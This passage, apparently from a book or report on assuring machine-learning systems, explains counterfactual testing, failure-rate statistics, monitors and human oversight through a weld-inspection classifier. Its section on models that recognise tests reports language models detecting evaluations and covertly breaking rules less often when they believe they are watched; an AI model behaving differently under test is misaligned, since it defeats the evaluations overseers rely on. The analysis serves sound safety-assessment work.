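*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes a good control for the traces that image editing leaves. The researchers removed one object from each picture and tested how this changed eight models' answers to questions about the picture. They also ran pictures through the same editor with an instruction to preserve the content. Removing an object changed the answers more than this reconstruction did, so editing traces alone don't explain the results.

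The weld tester could use the same control. Suppose the decision changes for 40 of 500 films when the editor removes the serial number, and for 34 when the editor is told to reproduce the film unchanged. Most of the 40 changes would probably be due to the editor. Without the control, the tester would have reported an 8% flip rate and attributed it to the serial number.

Another approach is to give both members of a pair the same model-generated traces. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes regenerating unedited pictures with the image model that made the edited ones. *RATE* (2024) deals with a similar problem in text, where a language model that rewrites an answer to change its sentiment may also alter the grammar or tone. The researchers had the model rewrite the text again to restore the original sentiment, then scored the result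 with a reward model, which rates answers. If only the sentiment had changed, the scores should have returned to their original values, but they didn't. Comparing the two rewrites is fairer than comparing either with the original, because a language model wrote both.

Testers can also check each edit. In the object-removal study, the researchers rejected a pair if more than 20% of the pixels had changed, or if less than half of the changed area belonged to the object. The share of candidates that passed all the filters was 35.5% for one dataset and 41.1% for the other. Even after this filtering, a manual audit of 141 examples found the edit and its description correct in 124, or 88%. If 12% of 400 weld films had faulty edits, those 48 films could account for all 32 changed decisions in the exposure example.

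Strict filters can also mislead, because the pairs they keep may not represent the original set. For example, a filter that rejects films with faint defects would remove the ones on which the model's decision is most likely to change. A tester should report how many films were rejected and what they had in common.

A check designed for everyday scenes may also be too loose for a radiograph. *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on edited pictures, including driving scenes, with changes such as turning a red traffic light green. It required more than 10% of the target region to change and less than 30% of the rest. The 30% limit might be reasonable for a street scene, but on a weld film it would let an editor smooth away a crack outside the target region.

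Ding and colleagues also repeated their test of one model with two different editors, and the choice of editor seems to have made little difference. The model's consistency score was 0.61 with one editor and 0.60 with the other. When they changed the language model that chose the edits and judged the answers, the scores fell to 0.53 and 0.54, although the margins of error overlap. Agreement between editors is reassuring, but two editors can leave similar traces.

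*PRISM* (2025) uses a classifier to check that an edited medical image has kept all its other attributes. The classifier can detect changes only in attributes it was trained to recognise, so it could miss a new texture in the background. If the edit changes a serial number in one corner, copying back the original pixels everywhere else avoids most of these difficulties.

### When the smallest change is hard to find

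It may be impossible to confirm that a particular change is the smallest one that would flip a decision. A model with 30 yes-or-no inputs has about a billion possible input combinations, which a program checking a million per second could get through in about 18 minutes. With 60 inputs, the same program would need about 36,500 years.

For some models, there are much faster methods than checking every combination. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews where such methods exist and adds new results. It defines a problem as efficiently solvable if the solving time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The negative results assume that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody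 has proved it.

| Model | Finding the smallest change | Guaranteeing a good approximation, with yes-or-no inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Efficient | Not needed |
| One weighted sum with a threshold | Efficient | Not needed |
| Monotonic model, whose output never falls when an input rises | Efficient | Not needed |
| Neural network with ReLU units, a common type | Hard | Impossible to do efficiently |
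| Sum or average of many decision trees | Hard | Impossible to do efficiently |
| Nearest-neighbour model, which copies the labels of similar examples | Hard with yes-or-no inputs | Impossible to do efficiently |

The last column contains the new results, which concern the sum that Wachter and colleagues minimise, the error in the output plus the size of the change. For these three types of model, no efficient method can guarantee a total within any fixed multiple of the best possible one, or even within a multiple that grows exponentially with the size of the model. For neural networks, the result holds even with a single hidden layer. The proofs translate a hard logic puzzle into a model, so that anyone who could efficiently find a tolerable counterfactual could also efficiently solve the puzzle.

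These worst-case results show that no efficient method would work for some models, but the weld classifier may not be one of them. The new theorems also don't cover continuous inputs, such as exact lengths. For nearest-neighbour models with continuous inputs, an efficient method exists for ordinary straight-line distance but not for the sum of absolute differences. Artelt and colleagues accept that imperfect search methods often produce useful explanations, and suggest that researchers stop insisting on the best one.

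If a loan applicant learns that an extra £6,000 would have got her the loan, the advice is useful even if £5,500 would have been enough. Overestimating the change needed is a bigger problem when someone uses its size as evidence of safety. If a search finds that raising an image's contrast by 1 changes a classifier's decision, a rise of 0.2 might also change it. The search can therefore reveal a weakness but can't rule out a worse one.

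Disclosing the search budget lets an inspector run a longer search. Finding the smallest change is easy for a weighted sum, but becomes hard if each candidate must also pass a plausibility check by a neural network. A counterfactual test involves no search, so testing 400 pairs takes only 800 runs of the classifier, however complicated the classifier is.

### An example without an equation

*Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2021) argues that a correct counterfactual is a poor explanation on its own. It draws on the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that explaining an outcome requires both a statement of the relevant conditions and a general equation that shows how the outcome would have differed under other conditions. The equation has to describe causes. For example, every man who takes birth control pills avoids pregnancy, so one can correctly deduce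 that John Jones, who takes them, won't become pregnant, but the pills don't explain why.

Mr Jones learned that an income of $35,000 would have been enough to get his loan. This is a counterfactual instance, a single changed input with a different output. It doesn't show whether his income had no effect on the model's output until it reached exactly $35,000, or whether $34,000 would have been enough if he had also enrolled on an MBA. White and d'Avila Garcez ask readers to imagine physicists who collected examples like this instead of looking for the governing equation.

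The two-feature film is a good test of the argument. The defect was 1.5 mm long, the contrast was 1, and the classifier cleared the film. Suppose the inspector knows only that it would have flagged the film if the defect had been 2 mm long. At least three rules fit this fact, with L for length and C for contrast:

| Flag the film if | Length raised to 2 mm | Contrast raised to 2 | A different film: 2.7 mm defect, contrast 0 |
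|---|---|---|---|
| 2L + C ≥ 5 | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| L ≥ 2 | Flagged | Cleared | Flagged |
| L × (C + 2) ≥ 6 | Flagged | Flagged | Cleared |

The length explanation is the same for all three classifiers. If the inspector also learns that raising the contrast to 2 would have made the classifier flag the film, she can rule out the second classifier but not the third, which would miss a long defect on a low-contrast film. If she had the classifier's equation, she could work out its decision for any film.

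White and d'Avila Garcez are therefore right that the inspector would need an equation to predict the classifier's other decisions. But the contrast example is still valuable without one, because one realistic pair of films is enough to refute any claim in the safety case that the classifier's decisions don't depend on contrast.

No short equation describes a real network. White and d'Avila Garcez recommend local equations, such as those from their method, CLEAR. In one of their examples, changing a person's status to "married" moved the model's output to 0.57, while the equation predicted 0.61. The equation applies only near that person's input, and fitting it requires varying each feature independently, which may produce unrealistic inputs.

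They also concede that an accurate equation may be too complex for people without technical training. They propose giving a data scientist the equation and a bank customer a simple chart of the most important features, with some counterfactual instances. Customers still need some warning about how features interact. Verma and colleagues describe a lender that tells a rejected applicant to increase his income. He does so by changing jobs, which resets his years in the job to zero, and the model rejects him again. The explanation should have included what had to stay the same.

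*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) points out that a counterfactual often applies to a single case, but people generalise from it to unrelated cases and may become overconfident. A counterfactual test is less likely to cause this mistake if the report gives the number of pairs tested and the range they covered, because the report then doesn't present the result as an explanation of the classifier.

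### Explanations that don't last

Small changes elsewhere can make a correct explanation out of date or replace it with a different one. Suppose the developers retrain the two-feature classifier so that it flags a film if 2L + C is at least 5.2 instead of 5. Lengthening the defect by half a millimetre is then no longer enough to get the film flagged. Banks and credit card companies update their models frequently, as Verma and colleagues note, so an applicant could follow the bank's advice for a year only for the new model to reject her.

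The explanation can also change even if the model stays the same. Whether length or contrast counts as the smaller change depends on how much each typically varies. The developers calculate this variation from a collection of films, so if the two changes are nearly tied, adding a few films could switch the explanation from one to the other.

With neural networks, a tiny change to the input can lead to a very different counterfactual. Many search programs adjust the input in small steps and stop when no small step improves the result, so searches that start from nearly identical inputs can end far apart. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, found that several popular methods have this weakness.

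One remedy is to look for a change that would still work if the model varied slightly. In the film example, adding 0.6 mm instead of 0.5 mm would still have worked after the retraining. This would no longer be the smallest change, but an applicant would probably prefer advice with a safety margin. Artelt and colleagues report that finding a change that works for every plausible version of a neural network is also computationally hard, so in practice someone would have to choose the margin by judgement.

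Disclosure helps here if each explanation includes the model version and the data used for the distance measure. A tester can rerun the same counterfactual test pairs and relations on a new model version and see which decisions changed. Repeating a search is less informative because it may find a different pair for each version.

### Models trained to look fair

Slack and colleagues also showed that a developer can train a model that favours one group but whose counterfactual explanations look fair to an auditor. They tested three defences against this on data about crime in US communities.

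The most effective defence was to add random noise to the search's starting point. With the ordinary search, the favoured group could get a good result with about a twentieth of the change that appeared necessary. Starting from a noisy point reduced this hidden advantage to a factor of 1.2, and the manipulated model's accuracy fell from about 81% to 75%. Reducing the number of features the search could use from 99 to 59, ten at a time, also made the manipulation less effective, with little effect on accuracy. A third defence, using a model with a quarter of the parameters, left much less room to hide the bias, but accuracy dropped from 80% to 72%.

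Slack and colleagues would also like search methods that are guaranteed to find the best result, because a developer couldn't then hide an easier change. The hardness results make such a guarantee unlikely for large neural networks, except in favourable cases.

The manipulation in their study relied on the developer knowing which search method the auditor would use. They point out that auditors could keep the method private, but public agencies often publish their tests, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does. They leave open whether a model trained to mislead auditors who use one search method would also mislead those who use another. Until someone settles this, an auditor would be wise to use more than one method.

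This seems to conflict with the advice to disclose everything to guard against cherry-picking. The company and the auditor can reconcile the two by disclosing at different times. The company would freeze the model and disclose its own search method in full. The auditor would then choose a method the company hadn't seen and publish it with the results.

Developers can also train a model to pass a counterfactual test if they know what the tester will change. A classifier trained on films with the serial number removed might pass that test and still rely on a manufacturer's mark on the opposite edge. Ding and colleagues make this harder by basing each test on the model's own explanation of its answer, so developers have no fixed set of edits to prepare for. But two versions of a model then get different tests, so testers can't compare their scores pair by pair.

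A plant could compare versions of the classifier on a fixed set of pairs and have an independent tester keep another set hidden for approval. The hidden set would need to include films the developers hadn't seen and changes they hadn't thought of. The tester would have to replace the set once the developers had used its failures to improve the classifier.

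## What passed tests prove and what trust they justify

Suppose an independent tester runs the weld classifier on a hidden set of films and it makes no mistakes. It could still fail in service, and the number of independent tests it passed limits how often. The calculation that gave 29 films for the detection target works for any failure rate p. A classifier passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, which must be below 5% for 95% confidence. At the borderline,

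(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, written for surgeons, credits this "rule of three" to the statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983. By this rule, a surgeon who has done 30 operations without a death could still have a death rate of up to about 10%.

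| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 29,956 |

The first row is the detection target for weld films, and aerospace engineers use the same figures. ASTM's *Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution* describes inspectors who must show 90% detection at 95% confidence for cracks of a critical size. According to *Optimizing Probability of Detection Point Estimate Demonstration*, NASA normally uses 29 flaws to qualify special inspection procedures.

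The rule applies to counterfactual tests too. If the tester changes the exposure of 400 films and the classifier never changes its decision, the flip rate could still be 0.75%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 pairs. Even then, the result would cover only changes in exposure, and the classifier could be wrong about both films in a pair.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long this kind of testing would take for aircraft software that may fail on only one 10-hour flight in a billion. At that rate, a single computer would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years. Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could fix faults as they found them and extrapolate the improvement.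 For one program, finding the last fault they had to fix would take about 340,000 years.

They found one favourable case, a system that rarely has to make a decision but that testers can run quickly. The weld classifier is like this. At a tenth of a second per film, it could read 30,000 films in 50 minutes. Collecting the films is the difficult part. If 2% of welds have actionable defects, the plant would have to make 1.5 million welds to get 30,000 defective ones.

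Testers sometimes use Bayesian methods, which combine the test results with a prior, or how likely each failure rate seemed before testing. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a common prior that treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n tests with f failures, the estimated failure rate is (f + 1)/(n + 2), so 29 passes give 1/31, or about 3.2%. With this prior, the company would need 28 films instead of 29 to meet the detection target.

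A more optimistic prior would further reduce the number of tests needed, but the company would have to justify it. A conservative method assumes the least favourable prior that fits the few beliefs an assessor can defend. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), this method required roughly ten times as many tests as a standard prior when there had been a few failures. With some starting beliefs, no number of later passes could make up for a single failure.

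A company can also reach zero misses by making its classifier more cautious. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this openly with software that estimates customers' ages at shop tills. The tester raises the age threshold until nobody under 18 in the test set passes as an adult, then counts how many adults the software would send to a shop assistant. In a simulation with 60 test customers under 18, the threshold was 23.4 years and 18% of adults needed a check. In another with 600, one very bad estimate pushed the threshold to 26.9 years, and 29% of adults needed a check.

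The weld company could similarly lower the score at which the classifier flags a film. A claim of zero misses therefore means little unless the company also reports how many sound welds the classifier flags.

### Why edited films are not independent tests

Edited versions of a film all show the same defect, so they add less evidence than the same number of new films. A company with only 30 defective films might make 1,000 versions of each, with different brightness, angles and noise, and report 30,000 passed tests. Applying the rule of three to that count would put the miss rate below 1 in 10,000, but the tests cover only the defects in the 30 original films. If the classifier easily detects a large pore in the original, it will probably detect it in nearly every version. If none of the 30 films shows a lack of fusion, none of the versions does either.

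Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem, which arises when they interview several people from the same household:

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of tests, m is the number of versions of each film, and ρ measures how similar the results for one film tend to be, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Applied to the 30,000 versions, it gives a rough idea of how much the evidence shrinks:

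| ρ | Effective number of tests | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | about 2,730 | 0.11% |
| 0.1 | about 297 | 1% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% |

The tester can't estimate ρ from a test without failures, because every result is the same. Unless the company has other evidence about ρ, it is safest to count films and claim no more than 30 tests. The edited versions still help show that the classifier's decisions on those 30 films are stable.

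The choice of films matters as well as the number. Suppose the classifier detects every large pore but only 70% of faint cracks. It would have a 49% chance of a perfect score on a test with 27 large pores and 2 faint cracks. If half the defects in service were faint cracks, the classifier would detect only 85% of defects and miss the target. The upper bound applies only to the mix of defects in the test.

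NASA's method avoids this problem by using flaws of about the same size, so the result applies to that size. According to guidance from AFGROW, a program for predicting how cracks grow, inspection trials gain little information from cracks so large that an inspector is almost certain to find them. Adding more of these cracks doesn't make the estimate more precise, so a company could add 1,000 obvious defects to its test and learn almost nothing new.

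### Combinations of conditions

The exposure test changed one factor, but real films differ in many. If ten factors, such as exposure, film type and metal thickness, each have three levels, there are 3^10 = 59,049 combinations. X-raying 400 welds under every combination would take 23.6 million films.

Changing one factor at a time takes only 21 conditions (the normal one and two others for each factor), but it misses faults that appear only when two factors change together. For example, the classifier might work at low exposure and on thick metal, but fail when both occur together.

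Software testers often choose conditions so that every pair of levels occurs together at least once. With ten factors, this takes fewer than 20 conditions, and one of them would include thick metal at low exposure. A fault that requires three particular levels at once would affect one combination in 27, and the tester could easily miss it.

The tester could also choose 300 combinations at random. If the classifier passed all 300, the tester could say with 95% confidence that it would fail on less than about 1% of all combinations. But 1% is about 590 combinations, and the plant might use one of them every day.

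A neural network may behave unpredictably at values between the three levels of each factor. The tester can reduce this risk by choosing random values within each range, so that developers can't prepare for three fixed exposures.

### New conditions and new versions

A classifier can fall below its target even if every film stays within the operating conditions. Suppose it detects 97% of defects in thick pipes and 80% in thin ones. If 90% of the defects in the test were in thick pipes, its overall detection rate would be 95.3%. If the plant later makes more thin pipes, and half of the defects are in each type, the rate will fall to 88.5%. Checking only for unfamiliar pipes would not reveal the drop, because the test included both types.

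For this reason, Adelard wants the description of the operating environment to include how often each kind of input occurs, as well as the limits on what can occur. It also notes that a classifier trained mostly on the plant's current films may be more accurate now, while one trained on a wider range may be less accurate but cope better with change.

Any new version of the classifier needs its own tests. According to Adelard, even a change in the order of the training data can significantly affect the resulting model. Testing many versions also makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. A version with a true detection rate of exactly 90% has a 4.7% chance of detecting all 29 defects in a set of 29 films. If the developers test 20 such versions, each on a fresh set of 29 films, there is a 62% chance that at least one will get a perfect score. An inspector who sees only that version's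 results will think the evidence is much stronger than it is. The company should therefore report how many versions it tested, or test its final choice on new films.

After approval, the company can look for signs that its safety case no longer holds. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan et al., 2026) recommends safety performance indicators, each of which checks a claim in the safety case while the system is running. For a system that detects people, the indicator could be the number of video frames in a row in which it misses someone. Five misses might mean that the claim has failed and that engineers must look for the cause.

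At the weld plant, radiographers check only one cleared film in twenty, so the number of defects they find would reveal a decline in the classifier slowly. If the classifier misses 2 defects in every 1,000 films, they will find on average one per 10,000 films. If its detection rate falls from 90% to 50%, it will miss 10 per 1,000, and they will find one about every 2,000 films. By then, about 19 other defective welds will have passed inspection. The plant could get an earlier warning by mixing films with known defects in with the new ones and counting how many the classifier flags.

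### Models that recognise tests

All these calculations assume that a system behaves in a test as it would in service. The weld classifier should do so if the test films resemble those it handles in service, but advanced language models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, which means that, given one test and one real conversation, it would pick out the test about 83% of the time. People scored 0.92, and guessing would score 0.5.

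This shows what models can do when asked. Some also mention, without being asked, that they may be in a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model did so in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. The figure may be an underestimate, because a model might suspect a test without writing this down. Both results describe models from 2025, and more capable ones may well recognise tests more often.

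Recognising a test matters for safety only if it changes a model's behaviour. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found causal evidence that it can. Models were less likely to break rules covertly when they thought they were being tested.

Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and always passes those, but otherwise fails once in 100 tries. If it recognised no tests, it would have a 4.9% chance of passing 300 in a row. Since only 60 of the 300 reveal its normal behaviour, its chance of passing them all is about 55%. If it recognised every test, it would always pass, and adding more tests of the same kind wouldn't help.

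Counterfactual tests can be especially easy for a model to recognise when it receives both versions together, as Vohra and Ravikiran found with job applications that differed only in the names. A tester can make recognition less likely by starting from real requests, changing one detail and sending the two versions separately among ordinary traffic. To find out whether recognition affects the model's behaviour, the tester can also change only the signs that a request is a test and check whether the model behaves differently.

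### A safety argument for a ventilator model

Test results and explanations are only part of a safety case. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021) drafted part of one for a neural network that predicts whether an intensive care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator in the next hour. The network uses 25 pieces of information about the patient, and had not been in clinical use when they wrote the paper. If doctors remove the breathing tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently, but leaving it in too long increases the risk of complications such as pneumonia.

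The top claim is that the model meets its safety requirement, which is that its predictions are timely. The claims beneath it follow the stages of development, and four of them have evidence from the study:

- The choice of model was reasonable. The network scored 0.923 for how well it ranked patients by readiness, where 0.5 is guessing. Logistic regression, the best of the readable models, scored 0.827.
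- The training data were suitable. Jia and colleagues trained one network on records that included patients who had needed the tube again within 48 hours, and one on records that left them out. They took a patient on whom the networks disagreed and estimated which training records had most affected the prediction. Three of the 15 most harmful records came from patients who had needed the tube again, so they chose the network trained without that group.
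- The model relies on clinically relevant information. By an attribution method, the most important features were the patient's level of sedation and the proportion of oxygen in the air supply. Age, gender and ethnicity had almost no influence, which matched clinicians' expectations.
- The model is robust. For one patient, the network strongly recommended continued ventilation, and a search found three changed records that would have reversed this. Each changed at least five features.

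Jia and colleagues say that one patient isn't enough to show robustness, and they leave that claim open. They also leave the claims about data management and software correctness undeveloped. They conclude that explanation methods are valuable for assuring safety but not sufficient, and that hospitals will often need clinical trials as well.

Another weakness in the evidence for robustness is that Jia and colleagues treat a larger distance to the nearest counterfactual as a sign of a more robust model. All three changed records included a successfully completed breathing trial, which ought to affect the advice. A network that ignored such trials would be less safe, but it might need even larger changes to reverse its decision.

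A counterfactual test would support the claim more directly. The tester could change each patient's heart rate by no more than the monitor's measurement error and require the advice to stay the same. In a separate test, the tester could add a failed breathing trial to each record and require that the network not recommend removing the tube more strongly than before.

The ranking score of 0.923 doesn't establish how often the network would recommend removing the tube too early, because that depends on the threshold a hospital chooses. To show that the rate was below 1%, the hospital would need to test the network on 299 patients who weren't ready for removal and get no wrong recommendations. Jia and colleagues' attribution results help clinicians look for mistakes in the network's reasoning, but they can't replace that test.

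### An air traffic control trial

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study from the Alan Turing Institute, describes a hypothetical trial. An AI agent recommends turns and changes of altitude to a human controller, who can accept, change or reject them, and the controller gives all instructions to pilots. The agent learned by trial and error, guided by rewards, in a simulation that draws on data from over 20 million flights. In the scenario, it has passed an assessment adapted from the training of human controllers. The agent is tiny by current standards, with about 8,320 parameters, but its reasoning can still be opaque.

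The controller needs to know quickly whether a recommendation is sensible. One suggested explanation is that the agent turned one aircraft because another was approaching from the right, and wouldn't have turned it if the second aircraft had been five nautical miles further away. This counterfactual uses terms that controllers already use. But reading it takes attention away from the traffic, and a controller may have only seconds to decide. The case study recommends measuring controllers' workload and response times with and without explanations.

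Jia and colleagues rely mainly on evidence from before deployment, whereas much of the evidence in the air traffic case would come from the trial. Engineers would monitor the agent for unfamiliar traffic and signs of uncertainty. A safety officer would watch the trial, and staff would record every recommendation that a controller rejected. An oversight board would decide in advance when to stop the trial.

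These precautions are necessary partly because the earlier tests have gaps. The agent trained on clean, complete data, but live radar data may arrive late or be missing. A good simulation result doesn't show how the agent would handle this, and explanations might not reveal the problem either, as in the example of the drifting temperature sensor.

The case study leaves open whether an agent that consistently performs well should count as safe if its developers can't fully explain its recommendations. It also warns that the training reward might give too little weight to a rare but critical situation. The agent would then be consistently wrong in that situation, and the error would be hard to detect with explanation methods alone. For a trial in one area with a controller in charge, good performance and effective supervision could reasonably be enough, but the developers would still have to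 show that controllers notice bad recommendations in time.

### Defence in depth

Independent safeguards can reduce how much evidence a company needs about its model. Suppose a plant allows no more than one weld in 10,000 to enter service with an actionable defect, and 2% of its welds have such a defect before inspection. The whole inspection process may then miss no more than 0.5% of defects. If the classifier were the only inspection, the company would have to test it on 598 defective films without a miss. If an ultrasonic inspection caught 95% of the defects that the classifier missed, the classifier could miss up to 10% of defects, and 29 films would be enough.

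This calculation requires the ultrasonic inspection to find 95% of the defects *that the classifier misses*. An inspection that finds 95% of all defects may do much worse on these. Suppose the classifier misses 100 of 1,000 defects and the ultrasonic inspection misses 50. If their failures are independent, about 5 defects will get past both. If both tend to miss the same small cracks, as many as 50 could get past both, ten times the plant's limit.

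Butler and Finelli found the same problem with running several separately written programs and comparing their answers. We can expect very high reliability from this method only if the programs fail independently, and they argued that experiments can't establish this at the reliability that aircraft need. The weld plant could count the defects that both inspections missed. But to show that both miss fewer than 0.5% of defects, it would need 598 defective welds without a shared miss, as many as for the classifier alone.

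The saving therefore depends on a good reason to think the safeguards fail from different causes. An ultrasonic inspection detects sound reflected inside the metal, so a poorly exposed film doesn't affect it. A second neural network trained on the same films would be a much weaker safeguard. This is also why the RegLab participants wanted barriers that were diverse as well as redundant.

Adelard describes three kinds of automatic monitor. An environment monitor checks that the inputs are within the operating conditions, for example by rejecting low-contrast films. A health monitor looks for signs of uncertainty inside the model. A behaviour monitor checks the output against limits known to be safe.

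Each type of monitor has weaknesses. Contrast is easy to measure, but a monitor that detects unfamiliar films in general has to learn from the classifier's training data and may have the same gaps. Adelard also warns against treating a model's confidence score as a probability or using it in reliability calculations. A behaviour monitor would have little to check in the weld classifier's output, because "cleared" is plausible for any film.

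Monitoring works better when an answer is easier to check than to produce. If an AI system designs a pipe support, engineers can calculate whether the design is strong enough before anyone builds it. Adelard suggests that such a system could be justifiable even if it failed very often, since engineers need only one good design.

A human supervisor is another common safeguard, but it works only if the person can notice a failure and has time to act. In Adelard's example, the safety driver in an autonomous car has to recognise dangerous driving soon enough to prevent a collision. Adelard also warns that organisations may use the human as a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for failures they had no realistic chance of preventing. A safety case that relies on a supervisor therefore needs evidence about the supervisor's performance as well as the model's.

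### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude people have towards a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system, so people can trust a bad system or distrust a good one. Drawing on a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Adelard says trust depends partly on the user's personality, experience and technical knowledge, and partly on how trustworthy the system appears. A clearer display could make the weld classifier appear more trustworthy without improving its detection rate.

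People often come to trust a system by working with it, but that experience can mislead them if they rarely see its mistakes. The radiographers would see every false alarm, because they check every flagged film, but they would find very few of the missed defects. They might distrust the classifier because of its false alarms, which are mostly a nuisance, and overlook the missed defects, which are more dangerous. If the developers reduced the false alarms by making the classifier less cautious, the radiographers would probably trust it more even though it would miss more defects.

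Test results give users better grounds for trust, but only for the version and conditions tested. A radiographer who knows that the classifier detected 45 of 46 defects in thick pipes has good reason to rely on that version for similar pipes, but that result doesn't justify relying on it for thin pipes or after an update. Adelard points out that trust can also become unjustified over time, because inputs change or because users start to believe a system has an understanding it lacks.

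### Whether explanations improve decisions

In experiments, explanations often increase people's trust in a system without improving their judgement of when to rely on it. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), Warren, Keane and Byrne asked 127 volunteers to predict the decisions of a simple AI system. Counterfactual explanations helped them predict more accurately than no explanation, but no more accurately than explanations that gave the cause of a decision. The volunteers were still more satisfied with the counterfactual explanations and trusted them more.

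A larger experiment with medical staff is closer to the weld radiographer's situation. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure, sometimes with advice from an AI model. Some clinicians also saw which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the advice.

| Advice | Change in accuracy from 73% without AI |
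|---|---|
| Standard model | 2.9 points higher |
| Standard model with explanations | 4.4 points higher |
| Deliberately biased model | 11.3 points lower |
| Deliberately biased model with explanations | 9.1 points lower |

With the biased model, clinicians did about 2 points better when they saw the explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they still did much worse than they had without AI. The explanations should have been most useful with this model, because they could show that it was relying on irrelevant parts of the image. A weld plant therefore can't assume that radiographers will notice a faulty classifier just because its heat map highlights the wrong place.

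Some evidence suggests that counterfactual explanations do better. In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI for Human-AI Collaborative Clinical Decision Making*, Lee and Chew (2023) asked seven therapists and ten laypeople to assess how well stroke patients moved. Both groups relied too much on wrong advice from the AI, but they did so 21% less when they saw counterfactual explanations than when they saw only the most important features. This is encouraging, but a study of 17 people is weak evidence about therapists in general, and weaker still about radiographers. Wrong advice also hurt the laypeople's performance more than the therapists', so an explanation that is safe for experts may mislead other users.

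Written explanations from language models can have the opposite effect. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made them more likely to rely on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Sources give people something to check, and a contradiction gives them a reason to doubt the answer. Without either, a fluent explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing.

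The weld plant could run a similar experiment before relying on its radiographers as a safeguard. It would show them films with known defects, including some that the classifier had wrongly cleared, and compare their decisions with no explanation, with a heat map and with a counterfactual explanation. It would count how many of the classifier's wrong decisions they corrected and how many of its right ones they overturned, and ask about their confidence separately. The limits on sample size apply here too. If 20 radiographers each read the same 50 films, the 1,000 decisions come from only 20 people and 50 films.
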